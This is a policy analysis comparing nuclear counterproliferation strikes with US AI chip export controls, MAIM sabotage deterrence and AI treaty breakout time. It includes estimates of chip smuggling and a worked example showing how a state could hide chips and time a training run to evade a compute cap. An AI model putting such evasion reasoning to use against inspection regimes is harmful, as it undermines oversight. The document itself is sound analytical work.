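*Attacking the Atom* (Kreps and Fuhrmann, 2011) examined 16 attacks on nuclear facilities between 1942 and 2007 and concluded that both skeptics and advocates had exaggerated their claims about whether such attacks work. Peacetime attacks modestly delayed the target's program. Wartime attacks were less effective because the attackers often missed or didn't know where the important sites were.

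The Allied campaign against Germany's nuclear program shows how hard even a good target can be to destroy. German scientists had chosen to build reactors that needed heavy water, and their only source was the Norsk Hydro plant in occupied Norway. British commandos failed to destroy it in 1942. In November 1943 Allied aircraft dropped hundreds of bombs on it, which set production back by a few months. When Germany tried to move the heavy water and equipment out of Norway in 1944, saboteurs sank the ferry carrying the shipment.

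The favorable result for peacetime attacks rests on very little evidence. By Fuhrmann and Kreps's count, only two such strikes took place between 1941 and 2012, the Israeli raids on Iraq and Syria. The Syrian raid almost certainly delayed a bomb, but the Iraqi raid may have brought one closer.

Kreps and Fuhrmann also found that the attacks that delayed a program came well before it posed an imminent threat, when international law offers the least justification. They call this a paradox. A raid can destroy much more of a young program, because such a program often depends on one building. The net-delay formula still seems to favor later attacks, since an early setback leaves the state more remaining work to speed up. Syria's reactor was nearly finished, but the rest of its program was not, and it had no plutonium to fall back on. Iran in 2025 had several plants and a large stock of enriched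 uranium, and the strikes added only about six months.

Fuhrmann and Kreps also count an attack's indirect effect on foreign suppliers, such as France's refusal to help Iraq after Osirak. This effect can last longer than the bomb damage, but only if the target needs foreign help and all the important suppliers are deterred.

### Counting covert operations

Doreen Horschig of CSIS has compiled a broader dataset that includes assassinations, sabotage and cyberattacks as well as air strikes. In *A Turn to Nuclear Counterproliferation*, she counts 70 known operations from 1940 to 2023, with 15 in the early 2020s, more than in the whole of the 1980s. Assassinations were the most common method, followed by air strikes, sabotage, cyberattacks and drone strikes, according to her replication data for *Turning a Blind Eye* (2024). Israel carried out a considerable share, but eight other states also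 used such methods (Horschig, *Reinforcing the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, 2024).

The upward trend is slight, and some of it may come from better reporting, since sabotage from the 1960s may still be unknown while a drone strike today is hard to hide. Horschig also counts operations against countries that already have nuclear weapons. One is a Russian group's attempt to hack three American national laboratories in 2022, whose purpose nobody outside the group knows. The three datasets contain 16 attacks, 70 operations and Jordan and Whitlark's nearly 100 incidents involving scientists, so how common these attacks appear depends on what one counts.

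Horschig writes that covert operations may delay a program but rarely halt it. She draws that judgment from earlier academic studies, not from her own count, so it isn't independent support for Kreps and Fuhrmann. Her own finding is that other governments usually limit themselves to verbal condemnation, and that their response depends on whether the target complains. Syria's silence about Al Kibar and the muted reaction that followed fit this pattern.

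### How the bargaining models fare

Bas and Coe predict that a government will watch a rival's program and attack when success seems near. The Al Kibar strike fits this prediction, since Israel acted when the reactor was perhaps weeks from starting. The Osirak strike fits only by Israel's own high estimate of how much plutonium the reactor could make. It still supports their model, because a government decides whether to attack based on what it believes about the program.

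The 2025 attack on Iran only partly fits the model. Iran's breakout time was under a week at the time, but it had already been down to about a week since 2022 without provoking an attack. By 2025, attacking had become less risky because Israel had weakened Iran's allies and air defenses. The model allows for this change, but progress toward a bomb does not explain the timing by itself.

The attack of February 2026 fits the model worst. US intelligence then thought Iran would need nine to twelve months to build a bomb, and Iran had no known working enrichment plant. Dawn's *What the attack on Iran’s nuclear sites means for the non-proliferation regime* argues that US officials' public statements suggested more concern about Iran's conventional missiles than about an imminent nuclear breakout. The model also treats any war as final, so it is of little use for analyzing a second attack on a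 country weakened by the first.

Attacks that governments considered but did not carry out support the prediction better. The Soviet Union proposed a joint attack on South Africa's program in the 1970s, after detecting apparent preparations for a nuclear test, but the United States showed no interest. President John F. Kennedy considered striking China in the early 1960s, shortly before its first nuclear test in 1964. The Pentagon planned to bomb Yongbyon when North Korea was unloading fuel that held several bombs' worth of plutonium. In all three cases, a program's apparent progress led a government to consider an attack, but the risks or the lack of a partner prevented one.

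Bas and Coe also predict that deals come either early or late in a program, and that late deals are more generous. South Korea and Taiwan gave way early, under threats to their reactors, credit and protection. North Korea in 1994 and Iran in 2015 were much closer to a bomb and got much more. North Korea got two power reactors and fuel oil, and Iran got sanctions relief and the right to keep enriching. Talks with Iran failed in 2010 and 2011, when it had enough low-enriched uranium for about one bomb, which could count as the middle period, when a deal is less likely. But there was also no deal between 2022 and 2025, when Iran was as close to weapons-grade uranium as it had ever been. The prediction is also hard to test strictly, because it's easy to call a program "early" or "late" after learning whether it led to a deal.

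The cases can't be used to test the related claim that states turn down an early deal because they expect a better one later, since that would require knowing what their leaders expected.

The model predicts that a slower program can escape attack and so become more worthwhile, and there is one good example of this. Around 2011, sabotage helped persuade Israeli officials that an Iranian bomb was still years away, which may have let Iran expand its program without being attacked. Horschig cites Stuxnet as an attack that encouraged Iran to go further. If it did, it probably did so by reassuring Iran's enemies, since Iran's leaders played down the damage. Osirak and the 2025 strikes may also have strengthened the desire for a bomb, but through fear of another attack, which is not the mechanism in the model.

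### What the lasting delays had in common

Of the conditions in the table, dependence on foreign suppliers best separates the delays that lasted from those that didn't. South Korea, Taiwan, Libya and Syria all relied on foreigners for a reactor, a plant or fuel that they couldn't easily replace. North Korea and Iran had engineers who could carry on without outside help, and Iraq had enough of them to start again. Pakistan also had an alternative, because it could turn to Khan's centrifuge designs when France withdrew.

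Whether a delay lasted also depended on what material and equipment the state still had afterward. North Korea kept its spent fuel under the freeze and could reprocess it as soon as the freeze ended. Iran kept its spare centrifuges under the 2015 deal, and its enriched uranium probably survived the 2025 strikes. By contrast, the United States took back Taiwan's plutonium, and Libya's equipment left the country. Syria kept tonnes of reactor fuel but had little use for it without a reactor.

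This suggests that dispersal was a smaller obstacle to attacking Iran's nuclear program than analysts had expected, and that concealment was a bigger one. Eisenstadt, an analyst at the Washington Institute, had warned that a single strike could not disable a program so dispersed and concealed, and Fuhrmann and Kreps made a similar argument in 2012. The attackers hit seven sites, according to The New Arab's *UN unable to inspect Iran nuclear sites after US-Israeli attacks*, and wrecked every enrichment plant known to be running. But Iran could hide uranium and spare centrifuges much more easily than a large plant.

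Being able to see a program helped, but it did not determine whether a delay lasted. Inspectors could see Iran's enrichment plants well both during the Stuxnet attack and under the 2015 deal, and neither delay lasted. Syria hid tonnes of fuel for almost two decades, yet its program did not recover. Good information helped most when outsiders were ready to act again. American officials repeatedly caught Taiwan breaking its promises, and each time they had enough influence to make it stop. Nobody intervened when Iraq rebuilt in the 1980s because it did so in secret.

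A change of motive affected how a delay ended more than how long it lasted. Park still wanted a bomb after losing the French plant, and Taiwan's military tried again a decade after its first defeat. A lack of means held both programs back until leaders with less reason to defend them took over. Libya is the only one of the four cases where the leader who had sought a bomb is known to have changed his mind. Outsiders did not need to change a government's wishes immediately, as long as they kept it short of some essential part until its politics changed.

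How outsiders used the time is harder to rank. Using it well clearly helped in South Korea, where the United States repaired the alliance. But the delay after the Syrian strike lasted even though nobody had a plan for the years that followed. Good use of the time probably mattered most where the state could restart quickly, as in North Korea and Iran, but outsiders achieved little with it there.

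### How far nine cases can be trusted

Three of the nine rows concern Iran, so the table compares only seven countries. Some conditions, such as dependence on foreign help, are true of exactly the four countries where the delay lasted. Four countries picked at random would match those four one time in 35. If a researcher tries five unrelated conditions, each true of four countries, the chance that at least one will match by luck is about one in seven. The actual risk is higher because the people judging each condition already know the outcome, and may conclude that a state had no other route because it didn't take one.

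The cases are also not a random sample. Fuhrmann argues that governments are more likely to attack when they expect to succeed, for instance because the target has a single vital facility. The record of past strikes therefore probably overstates how well a strike would have worked against the programs that governments left alone. These datasets are also biased in the other direction, because they all omit the complete successes, in which fear of sanctions or attack keeps a state from starting a program at all.

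Nobody can observe how each program would have progressed without the delay, and later wars make the results harder to interpret. War helped make the delay in Syria permanent, and it led to the end of the program Iraq had built after Osirak. If Saddam had not invaded Kuwait, Osirak would probably be the standard example of a failed preventive strike.

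## Export controls on AI chips as a way to delay a rival

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted China's access to advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. These controls are the largest attempt so far to slow a rival's AI development. They work by denying supplies, the same method Washington used to keep South Korea from getting a French reprocessing plant. Companies train leading AI models on tens of thousands of specialized chips and need more chips to run the models for customers. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of these chips, and TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan.

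### What the controls cover

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, requires exporters to get a license before sending chips above a set level of performance to China. For most of this period, its default was to refuse. BIS also claims authority over foreign goods made with American designs, software or equipment. By 2024 that claim covered almost every chip-making machine in the world, according to Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory*.

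Nvidia responded to the first rules by designing a slower chip for China, the H800. BIS then changed its performance test to catch the H800, and Nvidia designed the H20. The main changes were:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licenses for advanced AI chips, chip-making equipment and related technical help |
| October 2023 | A stricter performance test, and licenses for 43 countries to prevent reshipment |
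| December 2024 | Licenses for high-bandwidth memory and more equipment; 140 more companies and organizations on a restricted list |
| April 2025 | A license requirement for the H20, which Washington eased in July |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review for the H200, a more powerful chip |
| November 2026 | Licenses for foreign data centers that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies |

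The stated aims of the December 2024 rules were to slow China's development of advanced AI, because of its possible military uses, and to hold back China's own chip industry, according to Mondaq's *BIS Unveils New Semiconductor Rules Against China* (2024). The official announcement referred to limiting China's "ability to indigenize the production of advanced technologies".

BIS's January 2026 rule, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), allowed sales of the H200 to China. Among other conditions, exporters could send China no more than half as many chips as they shipped to American customers, and an independent American laboratory had to test the chips first. A separate order imposed a 25% tariff. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, said these sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem", according to Financial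 Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China despite $2.4 billion in sales?* (2026). Officials also seem to have concluded that selling older chips could slow China's push for independence, as Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* describes.

The United States has tried to delay China both by refusing to sell it AI chips, which leaves Chinese developers with less computing power, and by selling it chips, which leaves Chinese chipmakers with fewer customers.

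The rule of November 2026 tightened the controls again. Chinese companies had generally been free to rent American chips in other countries. Now an exporter needs a license to supply any data center that gives these companies more compute than a set threshold, equal to about 750 H100 chips according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the rule also formally repealed a worldwide licensing system from January 2025 that Washington had never enforced.

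### How much compute China has

Analysts usually measure compute in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same processing power on paper. Estimates of China's supply depend on what they include:

| What the estimate covers | China's compute | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Chips that Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025, without smuggled chips | Just over 5% of the world total | Epoch AI |
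| Chips that have ended up in China since 2022, including Chinese-made ones | About 10% of the world total | Epoch AI |
| Everything Chinese companies can use, including smuggled chips and chips rented abroad | About 2.8 million H100-equivalents, or 14% of a world total of 20 million | ChinaTalk |

The first two figures come from Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI development, and the third comes from *How Much Compute Does China Have?* in the newsletter ChinaTalk. According to Epoch AI, 72% of the compute has gone to the United States, about seven times China's share.

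China's own chips do not make up the difference. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make about 1.5 million of them in 2026, while Nvidia will make about 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also much weaker. Its best one has roughly half the processing power of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Huawei's output for the year would be about 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million.

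The best evidence that the controls have caused a delay is that they target both main causes of this shortfall. Huawei cannot get enough high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to the processor. If it used only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay near 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Its manufacturer, SMIC, cannot buy the most advanced machines for printing circuits, so TSMC will fit about twice as many transistors as SMIC into the same area for the rest of the decade. China would probably have trailed in making both the memory and the machines even without the controls, but it could have bought them abroad.

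Smuggling makes up part of the shortfall. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's compute. The plausible range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. The figure combines two estimates. The first starts with the nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents that indictments and news reports described as diverted, and adjusts for undetected cases. The second multiplies the number of Chinese resellers by the amount each might sell. The range is wide mainly because the share of smuggling that is detected could be anywhere from 10% to 80%.

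Trade records also suggest large-scale smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. But the median estimate of smuggled compute is only about 3% of the world's total, so smuggling has reduced China's shortage without ending it.

### What the gap between models can show

Chinese models are closer to American ones than the difference in compute suggests. Since 2023 the best Chinese model has trailed the best American one by an average of seven months on Epoch AI's index of capabilities, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Epoch AI also found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The UK AI Security Institute put the lag on cyber tasks at four to seven months.

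Stanford University's 2026 AI Index concluded that the gap between the two countries had "effectively closed". According to Business Today (2026), the best American model led by only 2.7% in March 2026. A small difference in scores could still mean a lag of several months if progress on the test is slow. But Stanford also found that the two countries had traded the lead several times since early 2025, whereas Epoch AI found the United States ahead throughout, so the choice of test matters. Months of lag are also hard to measure because companies release models at irregular intervals. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 points out that comparing a model with the nearest rival above it gives a different answer from comparing it with the nearest one below.

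None of these figures isolates the effect of the controls. The gap between open and closed models partly reflects which companies choose to publish their models, and some open models are American. Cyber tasks test only one kind of skill. Epoch AI's seven-month average compares the two countries, but it begins in 2023, after the controls started, and nobody knows what the gap would have been without them. Chinese developers also have other disadvantages. The six leading Chinese AI firms earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

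Chinese models are closer to American ones than the gap in compute would suggest. If each country's compute tripled every year (an illustrative rate), a country with a seventh of its rival's compute would be about 21 months behind in compute. The average lag between models is only a third of that. Chinese developers may have used their chips more efficiently, concentrated them on a few models, or learned from published American research. The chip shortage may also do more harm in ways that test scores don't measure, by limiting how many customers a company can serve and how many experiments it can run.

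### What was under way before 2022

China was trying to build its own chip industry long before the controls. It set up a national investment fund for semiconductors in 2014, and in 2015 the government's Made in China 2025 plan set targets for replacing foreign components. Huawei launched its first Ascend AI chip for data centers in 2019. By the summer of 2022, SMIC was already making chips with a 7-nanometer process, which is close to the best it can do today. The controls did not start this effort, although they may have sped it up.

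There is also no clean baseline for measuring the change, because some of the work done before October 2022 was a response to American pressure. The United States had put Huawei on its restricted list in 2019 and was already limiting China's access to some chip-making equipment.

### Whether the controls sped China up

Huawei's growth is the most visible evidence that export controls sped up China's own chip production. The company reportedly made 200,000 AI chips in 2024, and Epoch AI estimates its output at 800,000 in 2025 and 1.5 million in 2026. The Chinese government has supported Huawei and competitors such as Cambricon and Moore Threads, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia gets US licence for small amount of H200 chip exports to China*. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) links the controls to faster Chinese chip production and argues that scarcity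 probably encouraged many of China's innovations in AI software.

But Huawei's sales have grown faster than China's ability to make chips domestically. Analysts who took apart Huawei's leading chip of 2025 found processors from TSMC and memory from South Korea. Huawei had stockpiled and smuggled these parts, and Epoch AI expects it to use up the stockpile in 2026. Much of its recent growth therefore came from getting around the controls rather than from replacing foreign suppliers.

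Few leading Chinese models have depended on Chinese chips. WireScreen, a supply-chain data company, reports in *GPU & AI Compute Intelligence* that Chinese firms made 41% of the AI-server chips shipped in China in 2025. Yet developers had trained only two of 22 notable Chinese models on domestic chips. The Chinese company Meituan has since claimed to have trained a very large model on 50,000 domestic chips, but Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* treats the claim as unproven.

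Critics also point to DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose V3 and R1 models attracted worldwide attention in early 2025. A Brookings article quoted in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argued that the controls "may actually be accelerating" China's progress by forcing engineers to use limited compute more efficiently. DeepSeek is an imperfect example because its success partly reflects a loophole. It relied on H800s, according to *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026), and Nvidia had designed those chips to be legal under the 2022 rules. Even developers with plenty of chips want to use them efficiently, because any saving lets them train a better model.

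It is easier to show that the controls failed to slow research on algorithms than that they sped it up. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) examined how many known AI techniques researchers could still have discovered under various limits on compute. It concluded that export controls were unlikely to slow such discoveries in rival states, because those states probably already had enough hardware.

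The controls both help and hinder China's chip industry. Refusing to sell Nvidia's chips gives Huawei customers it would otherwise struggle to win. In 2024, while it was still legal, sellers delivered about a million weaker Nvidia chips to China, five times Huawei's reported output. But refusing to sell equipment and memory limits how many chips Huawei can make. In the net-delay formula, extra effort shortens the remaining work, but here extra money and engineers can help only as fast as China can replace the missing machines and memory.

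So far the limits on supply have outweighed the extra demand, but that may not last. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable memory as Huawei in 2026, but 11 times as much in 2028, as Chinese memory production grows. If the controls have sped up China's chipmaking, most of the effect would appear around 2030 or later. Huawei also plans to stack layers of circuits in that period to compensate for SMIC's older process.

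### The chips that Beijing turned away

The United States partly reopened sales of better chips to China in 2026. By May, it had cleared ten Chinese companies to buy H200s, but they held back after guidance from their own government, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200 AI chips*. Beijing wanted to encourage domestic chips and reportedly worried that American officials could tamper with H200s as they passed through the United States. Beijing had already restricted imports of the weaker H20 in 2025.

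Several large Chinese internet companies eventually got about 10,000 H200s each. By November about 600,000 more were being held in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large-scale imports, according to a Reuters report in Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. Nvidia then said it had stopped shipping H200s to China. It had sold China $2.4 billion of H200s and related products in the previous quarter. If those sales included all 600,000 chips, the price would be only $4,000 a chip, so either Nvidia had not yet recorded most of the sales or the 600,000 figure is too high.

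If the count is right, Beijing was holding back about two-thirds as much compute as Huawei will produce in 2026. Some of China's shortage is therefore now the result of Beijing's own choice rather than American policy.

Beijing's refusal also weakens the argument that selling older chips will keep China dependent. Sales can only take customers from Huawei if the Chinese government allows those customers to buy. The controls may have made this problem worse, because a supplier that has cut off its customers once cannot credibly promise not to do it again. Even a government that prefers Nvidia's chips has reason to pay for a domestic alternative as insurance. Iran kept its spare centrifuges under the 2015 deal for a similar reason.

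### The arguments for and against

Supporters of export controls emphasize how much China could gain from unrestricted sales. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, calculated that three million H200s would give China more compute in 2026 than it could make until 2028 or 2029. This is plausible, since that many chips would be more than three times Huawei's output for the year. The think tank also claimed that even a hundredfold increase in production by 2027 would not bring Huawei to half of Nvidia's output. That is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's figures, which imply that a 13-fold increase would reach half of Nvidia's 2026 output. But Huawei is unlikely to achieve even a 13-fold increase soon.

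The critics' best argument is that Washington will lose much of its influence over Chinese companies in the long term. Once these companies redesign their products to avoid American parts, they are unlikely to switch back. CSIS researchers warned of this in 2024. A government that expects the most important advances in AI before 2030 might reasonably accept that loss. But if the competition lasts for decades, a few years of delay might not be worth creating a strong rival industry.

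The controls also have drawbacks for the United States. The investment bank Jefferies estimated that the November 2026 rule could reduce Nvidia's data-center revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion the next year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Nvidia replied that unmet demand elsewhere would make up for the loss. Another CSIS study found no harm to innovation at thirty firms, which suggests that the commercial damage has so far been limited. Chinese retaliation may do more harm. Beijing threatened countermeasures after the November rule, and it can restrict exports of rare earths and of metals such as gallium and germanium, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War With US*.

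### How chips differ from nuclear supplies

The researcher Haydn Belfield has called the chip controls "the beginnings of a de facto non-proliferation regime", according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). But reprocessing plants are rare and have few buyers, while Nvidia sells millions of chips a year to ordinary businesses. The controls work only if officials can tell who is using the chips after a sale, notice when someone diverts them through another country, and stop restricted companies from renting them. The rules alone don't give officials these abilities, and no equivalent of the IAEA sends inspectors to count the chips.

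However, chip controls can leak more than nuclear controls and still work. A state needs about 25 kg of U-235 for a bomb, and that material remains useful for decades. An AI developer needs a continuing supply of chips, because the ones it has soon fall behind newer ones. There is also no fixed amount of compute that would be enough for China. A steady shortage can therefore help the United States stay ahead for years without ever stopping China. But if the American aim is to keep China from reaching a particular dangerous capability, a lag of seven months means only that China gets there seven months later.

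Trained models are also easier to spread than bombs, because anyone can copy an open-weight model at almost no cost. As *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) notes, chip controls may slow the training of future models, but they cannot stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing one it has already trained.

China's size is probably the most important difference from the nuclear cases. South Korea and Taiwan gave in to American pressure because they depended on the United States for protection. China does not need that protection, and it has a large chip industry and ways to retaliate. The controls can still hurt it because it relies on foreign suppliers for the best equipment and memory, but it has the money and engineers to look for replacements. In that respect it is more like Pakistan than Libya. Pakistan already had a centrifuge program when France backed out of selling it a reprocessing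 plant.

Washington can offer to ease export controls in exchange for concessions, as it can with sanctions. But in 2026 Beijing declined most of the chips it was offered, which suggests that access to older American chips would now win few concessions.

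## Breakout time and sabotage in proposals to restrain AI development

Export controls limit the chips a rival can buy but not how it uses them. Other proposals would limit what the rival builds. Some rely on threats to sabotage any project that comes close to giving one country power over the rest. Others call for the United States and China to agree on limits and inspect each other. Both approaches borrow from nuclear policy and depend on how quickly a state could reach a dangerous capability once it decided to.

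### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang introduced the idea of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Hendrycks directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang co-founded the data company Scale AI. They expect that if a state tries to dominate the others by getting superintelligence first, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, its rivals will sabotage the project before it succeeds. A state that foresees this has a reason to hold back.

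The motive for sabotage is again the commitment problem. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that a state with the only superintelligence might invent weapons that defeat its rivals' nuclear forces, and that Russia, for example, would not trust an American promise to use the technology peacefully. They also think rivals have the means to interfere, because leading AI projects need data centers too large and hot to put underground easily, most laboratories have lax security, and the supply chain for the best chips is fragile.

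Sabotage could begin with covert interference and escalate to open cyberattacks, then to strikes on data centers, and finally to threats against targets unrelated to AI. Starting with the mildest measures gives the rival a chance to back down. Under the proposal, governments would also discuss which activities would provoke sabotage, avoid fortifying data centers in ways that look like a drastic escalation, and introduce inspections.

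The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War threat to answer a nuclear attack with another. But under MAIM states would act first, and Hendrycks and Khoja compare it to "the ongoing US preemption of Iran's nuclear-development efforts". They wrote that in September 2025, before the second war with Iran made the comparison less encouraging. The strikes that June had already ended most inspections. MAIM requires rivals to monitor each other's projects, so an attack that makes a program harder to monitor weakens the arrangement it is meant to enforce.

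### Red lines and visibility

A threat works best if both sides know what will trigger it. The main trigger in MAIM is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human involvement. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, which favors an international halt to frontier AI, objects in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that this is the latest possible moment to react. It sees an "extremely short 'breakout' distance" between acceptable uses, such as automated programming, and a decisive military advantage. A state could also approach the line in small steps, none of them large enough to justify an attack, much like the "creep-out" that Heinonen feared in Iran. Developers often can't predict what their next model will be able to do.

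Hendrycks and Khoja reply that vague lines can deter. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and nobody has brought down the US power grid that way. This illustrates how vagueness can deter one dramatic act, but it is a weaker guide to research that advances a little every month, where a government could cross the line without knowing it. Hendrycks and Khoja also respond to the objection that a recursion might take only days or weeks, saying that most projections put it at months to years.

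Rivals also have to detect when a project is approaching the line, which Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) is harder than the proposal assumes. Hendrycks and colleagues hope the threat of sabotage will give states leverage to demand inspections. MIRI calls this circular, because a state needs good information before it can make a credible threat about a particular project. Barnett and Scher add in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) that security at AI laboratories would have to be strong enough to keep models away from terrorists but weak enough for foreign governments to watch and sabotage the work.

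### If sabotage only delays

MIRI also doubts that sabotage could stop a determined state. Developers can restart a damaged training run from a saved copy, and computing hardware may be spread across many sites and owners. Stuxnet, which MIRI cites, probably affected only about 11% of the centrifuges within its reach. In the tabletop exercises MIRI describes, American and Chinese sabotage slowed both sides' AI projects but never halted them.

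This matters because of an objection by Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, a research organization, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A state that gives up its project loses the project, and so does a state that races and suffers sabotage. If the two losses are equal, the state might as well race. The objection can be put as a simple condition. Racing is a bad bet only if:

q × K > (1 − q) × V

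Here V is the value of success, q is the probability that sabotage stops the project, and K is how much worse off a sabotaged state is than one that never raced. If K is zero, a state gains on average by racing unless sabotage is certain to work. If sabotage works 80% of the time, K must be more than a quarter of V for racing to leave the state worse off on average.

K is unlikely to be zero, since a state that holds back keeps its data centers and can use them for ordinary AI services. But if V is world dominance, even the most expensive data centers are worth only a small fraction of it. The rest of K would have to come from punishment that extends beyond the AI project, as MIRI also concludes, and such punishment brings a much higher risk of war.

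Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful without preventing superintelligence. Threats could steer a rival away from the riskiest methods and make it spend resources on protection. A rival that continued anyway would also reveal its intentions. This is a reasonable defense, but it makes MAIM another way to gain time. The value of that time depends on how hard the rival works to recover, and the same uncertainty makes the Osirak strike difficult to judge.

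Hendrycks and Khoja argue that critics blame MAIM for escalation dangers that any race to superintelligence would create. This reply only partly succeeds because, as Wildeford notes in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, it is unclear whether the original argument was a prediction or a recommendation. If governments will sabotage each other anyway, MAIM didn't cause the danger. But anyone who recommends the policy has to show that open threats make war less likely than the alternatives do. Wildeford also lists the difficulty of identifying an attacker among MAIM's weaknesses. Hendrycks and Khoja say the threat works without attribution. That may be true of its effect on the targeted project, but a government could still retaliate against the wrong country.

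The two sides have moved closer on what should follow. MIRI wants red lines much earlier, when advanced chips are made or gathered in data centers, where outsiders can count them. Earlier red lines would also delay some of AI's benefits. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that the more stable forms of MAIM include verification and enforcement, and see threats as a path toward agreements on both.

### What breakout time would mean under an agreement

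MIRI has drafted a treaty of this kind. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would track AI chips, restrict dangerous research and cap the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The halt would last until development could proceed safely, which MIRI says could take decades.

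*AI breakout time*, an essay published on the forum LessWrong in September 2026, takes its method from the 2015 Iran deal. It proposes judging a permitted model by how long a skilled, well-funded team would need to turn it into a dangerous one, rather than by whether it is already dangerous. The essay defines "dangerous" as fully autonomous self-improvement or the ability to carry out attacks with biological weapons. It recommends a breakout time of at least two to three years, because estimates are so uncertain that an estimated three years might really be one.

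Regulators could lengthen breakout time by allowing fewer chips or only weaker models. The essay suggests destroying the trained parameters, or weights, of leading systems such as OpenAI's GPT-6, and tightening the limits again if someone leaks a more efficient training method. These measures would be far more intrusive than a freeze at today's level.

A better AI model can help researchers build the next one, whereas enriched uranium does not make centrifuges spin faster. The essay draws this contrast by saying that every pound of uranium takes the same work and that having half a bomb's worth doesn't speed up the other half. The contrast is sound, but this description is misleading about enrichment levels, since the early stages take most of the work.

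### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that an agreement bans any training run of 10^27 operations or more, and that a state has hidden 10,000 chips, each delivering 4 × 10^14 operations a second. Together they deliver 4 × 10^18 operations a second, so the smallest banned run would take 2.5 × 10^8 seconds, or about 7.9 years. That looks like ample breakout time.

Now suppose that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for the same result threefold each year:

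| Run begins | Operations needed | Length of run | Finished, counted from the start of the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 10^27 | 7.9 years | 7.9 years |
| After 1 year | 3.3 × 10^26 | 2.6 years | 3.6 years |
| After 2 years | 1.1 × 10^26 | 0.9 years | 2.9 years |
| After 3 years | 3.7 × 10^25 | 3.5 months | 3.3 years |
| After 4 years | 1.2 × 10^25 | 5 weeks | 4.1 years |

A cheater does best by waiting about two years and then training for less than one. While it waits, it only has to hide its chips, and inspectors then have 11 months to catch the run, instead of the nearly eight years they would have if training began immediately. The later run also needs only about a ninth of the banned number of operations, so it would be legal under the original cap. A fixed cap would stop ruling out the same capability, so regulators would have to cut it by two-thirds every year.

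The result depends heavily on the rate of algorithmic progress. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, a nearly threefold reduction each year. Their 95% confidence interval was five to 14 months. Over that range, a run begun after two years would take from about three and a half months to 2.4 years. Their data end in 2023, so they don't show how much faster progress becomes when AI systems do more of the research.

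Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, argues that a compute cap alone won't pause AI, because algorithms and training data keep improving. MIRI's draft and *AI breakout time* both propose restricting research as well. That could slow the decline shown in the table, but inspectors would have to police ideas, which are much easier to hide than chips.

The number of hidden chips matters just as much. Epoch AI's median estimate of the compute smuggled into China by the end of 2025 is 66 times the stock in this example, if each hidden chip counts as one H100. A single project that assembled all of that compute would finish the original run in about six weeks.

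### How a pause can wear out

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a different reason for breakout time to shrink during a pause. Two countries stop improving their models but keep adding chips. The follower is six months behind, yet would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped, because most of its progress comes from the leader's ideas and it has less to learn as the gap closes. If the follower's own research runs at a constant speed, the catch-up time is:

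T = ln(1 + u) / δ

δ is the fraction of the gap that the leader's ideas close each month, and u is the ratio of that progress to the follower's own research when the leader stops. With u = 3.9 and δ = 0.13, T is about 12 months.

If the follower starts a secret program later in the pause, it has more chips and catches up faster. In Gan's full simulation, the time to catch up falls to 8.6 months for a program started one year into the pause and 5.7 months for one started after two years, although the two countries' permitted models have not changed.

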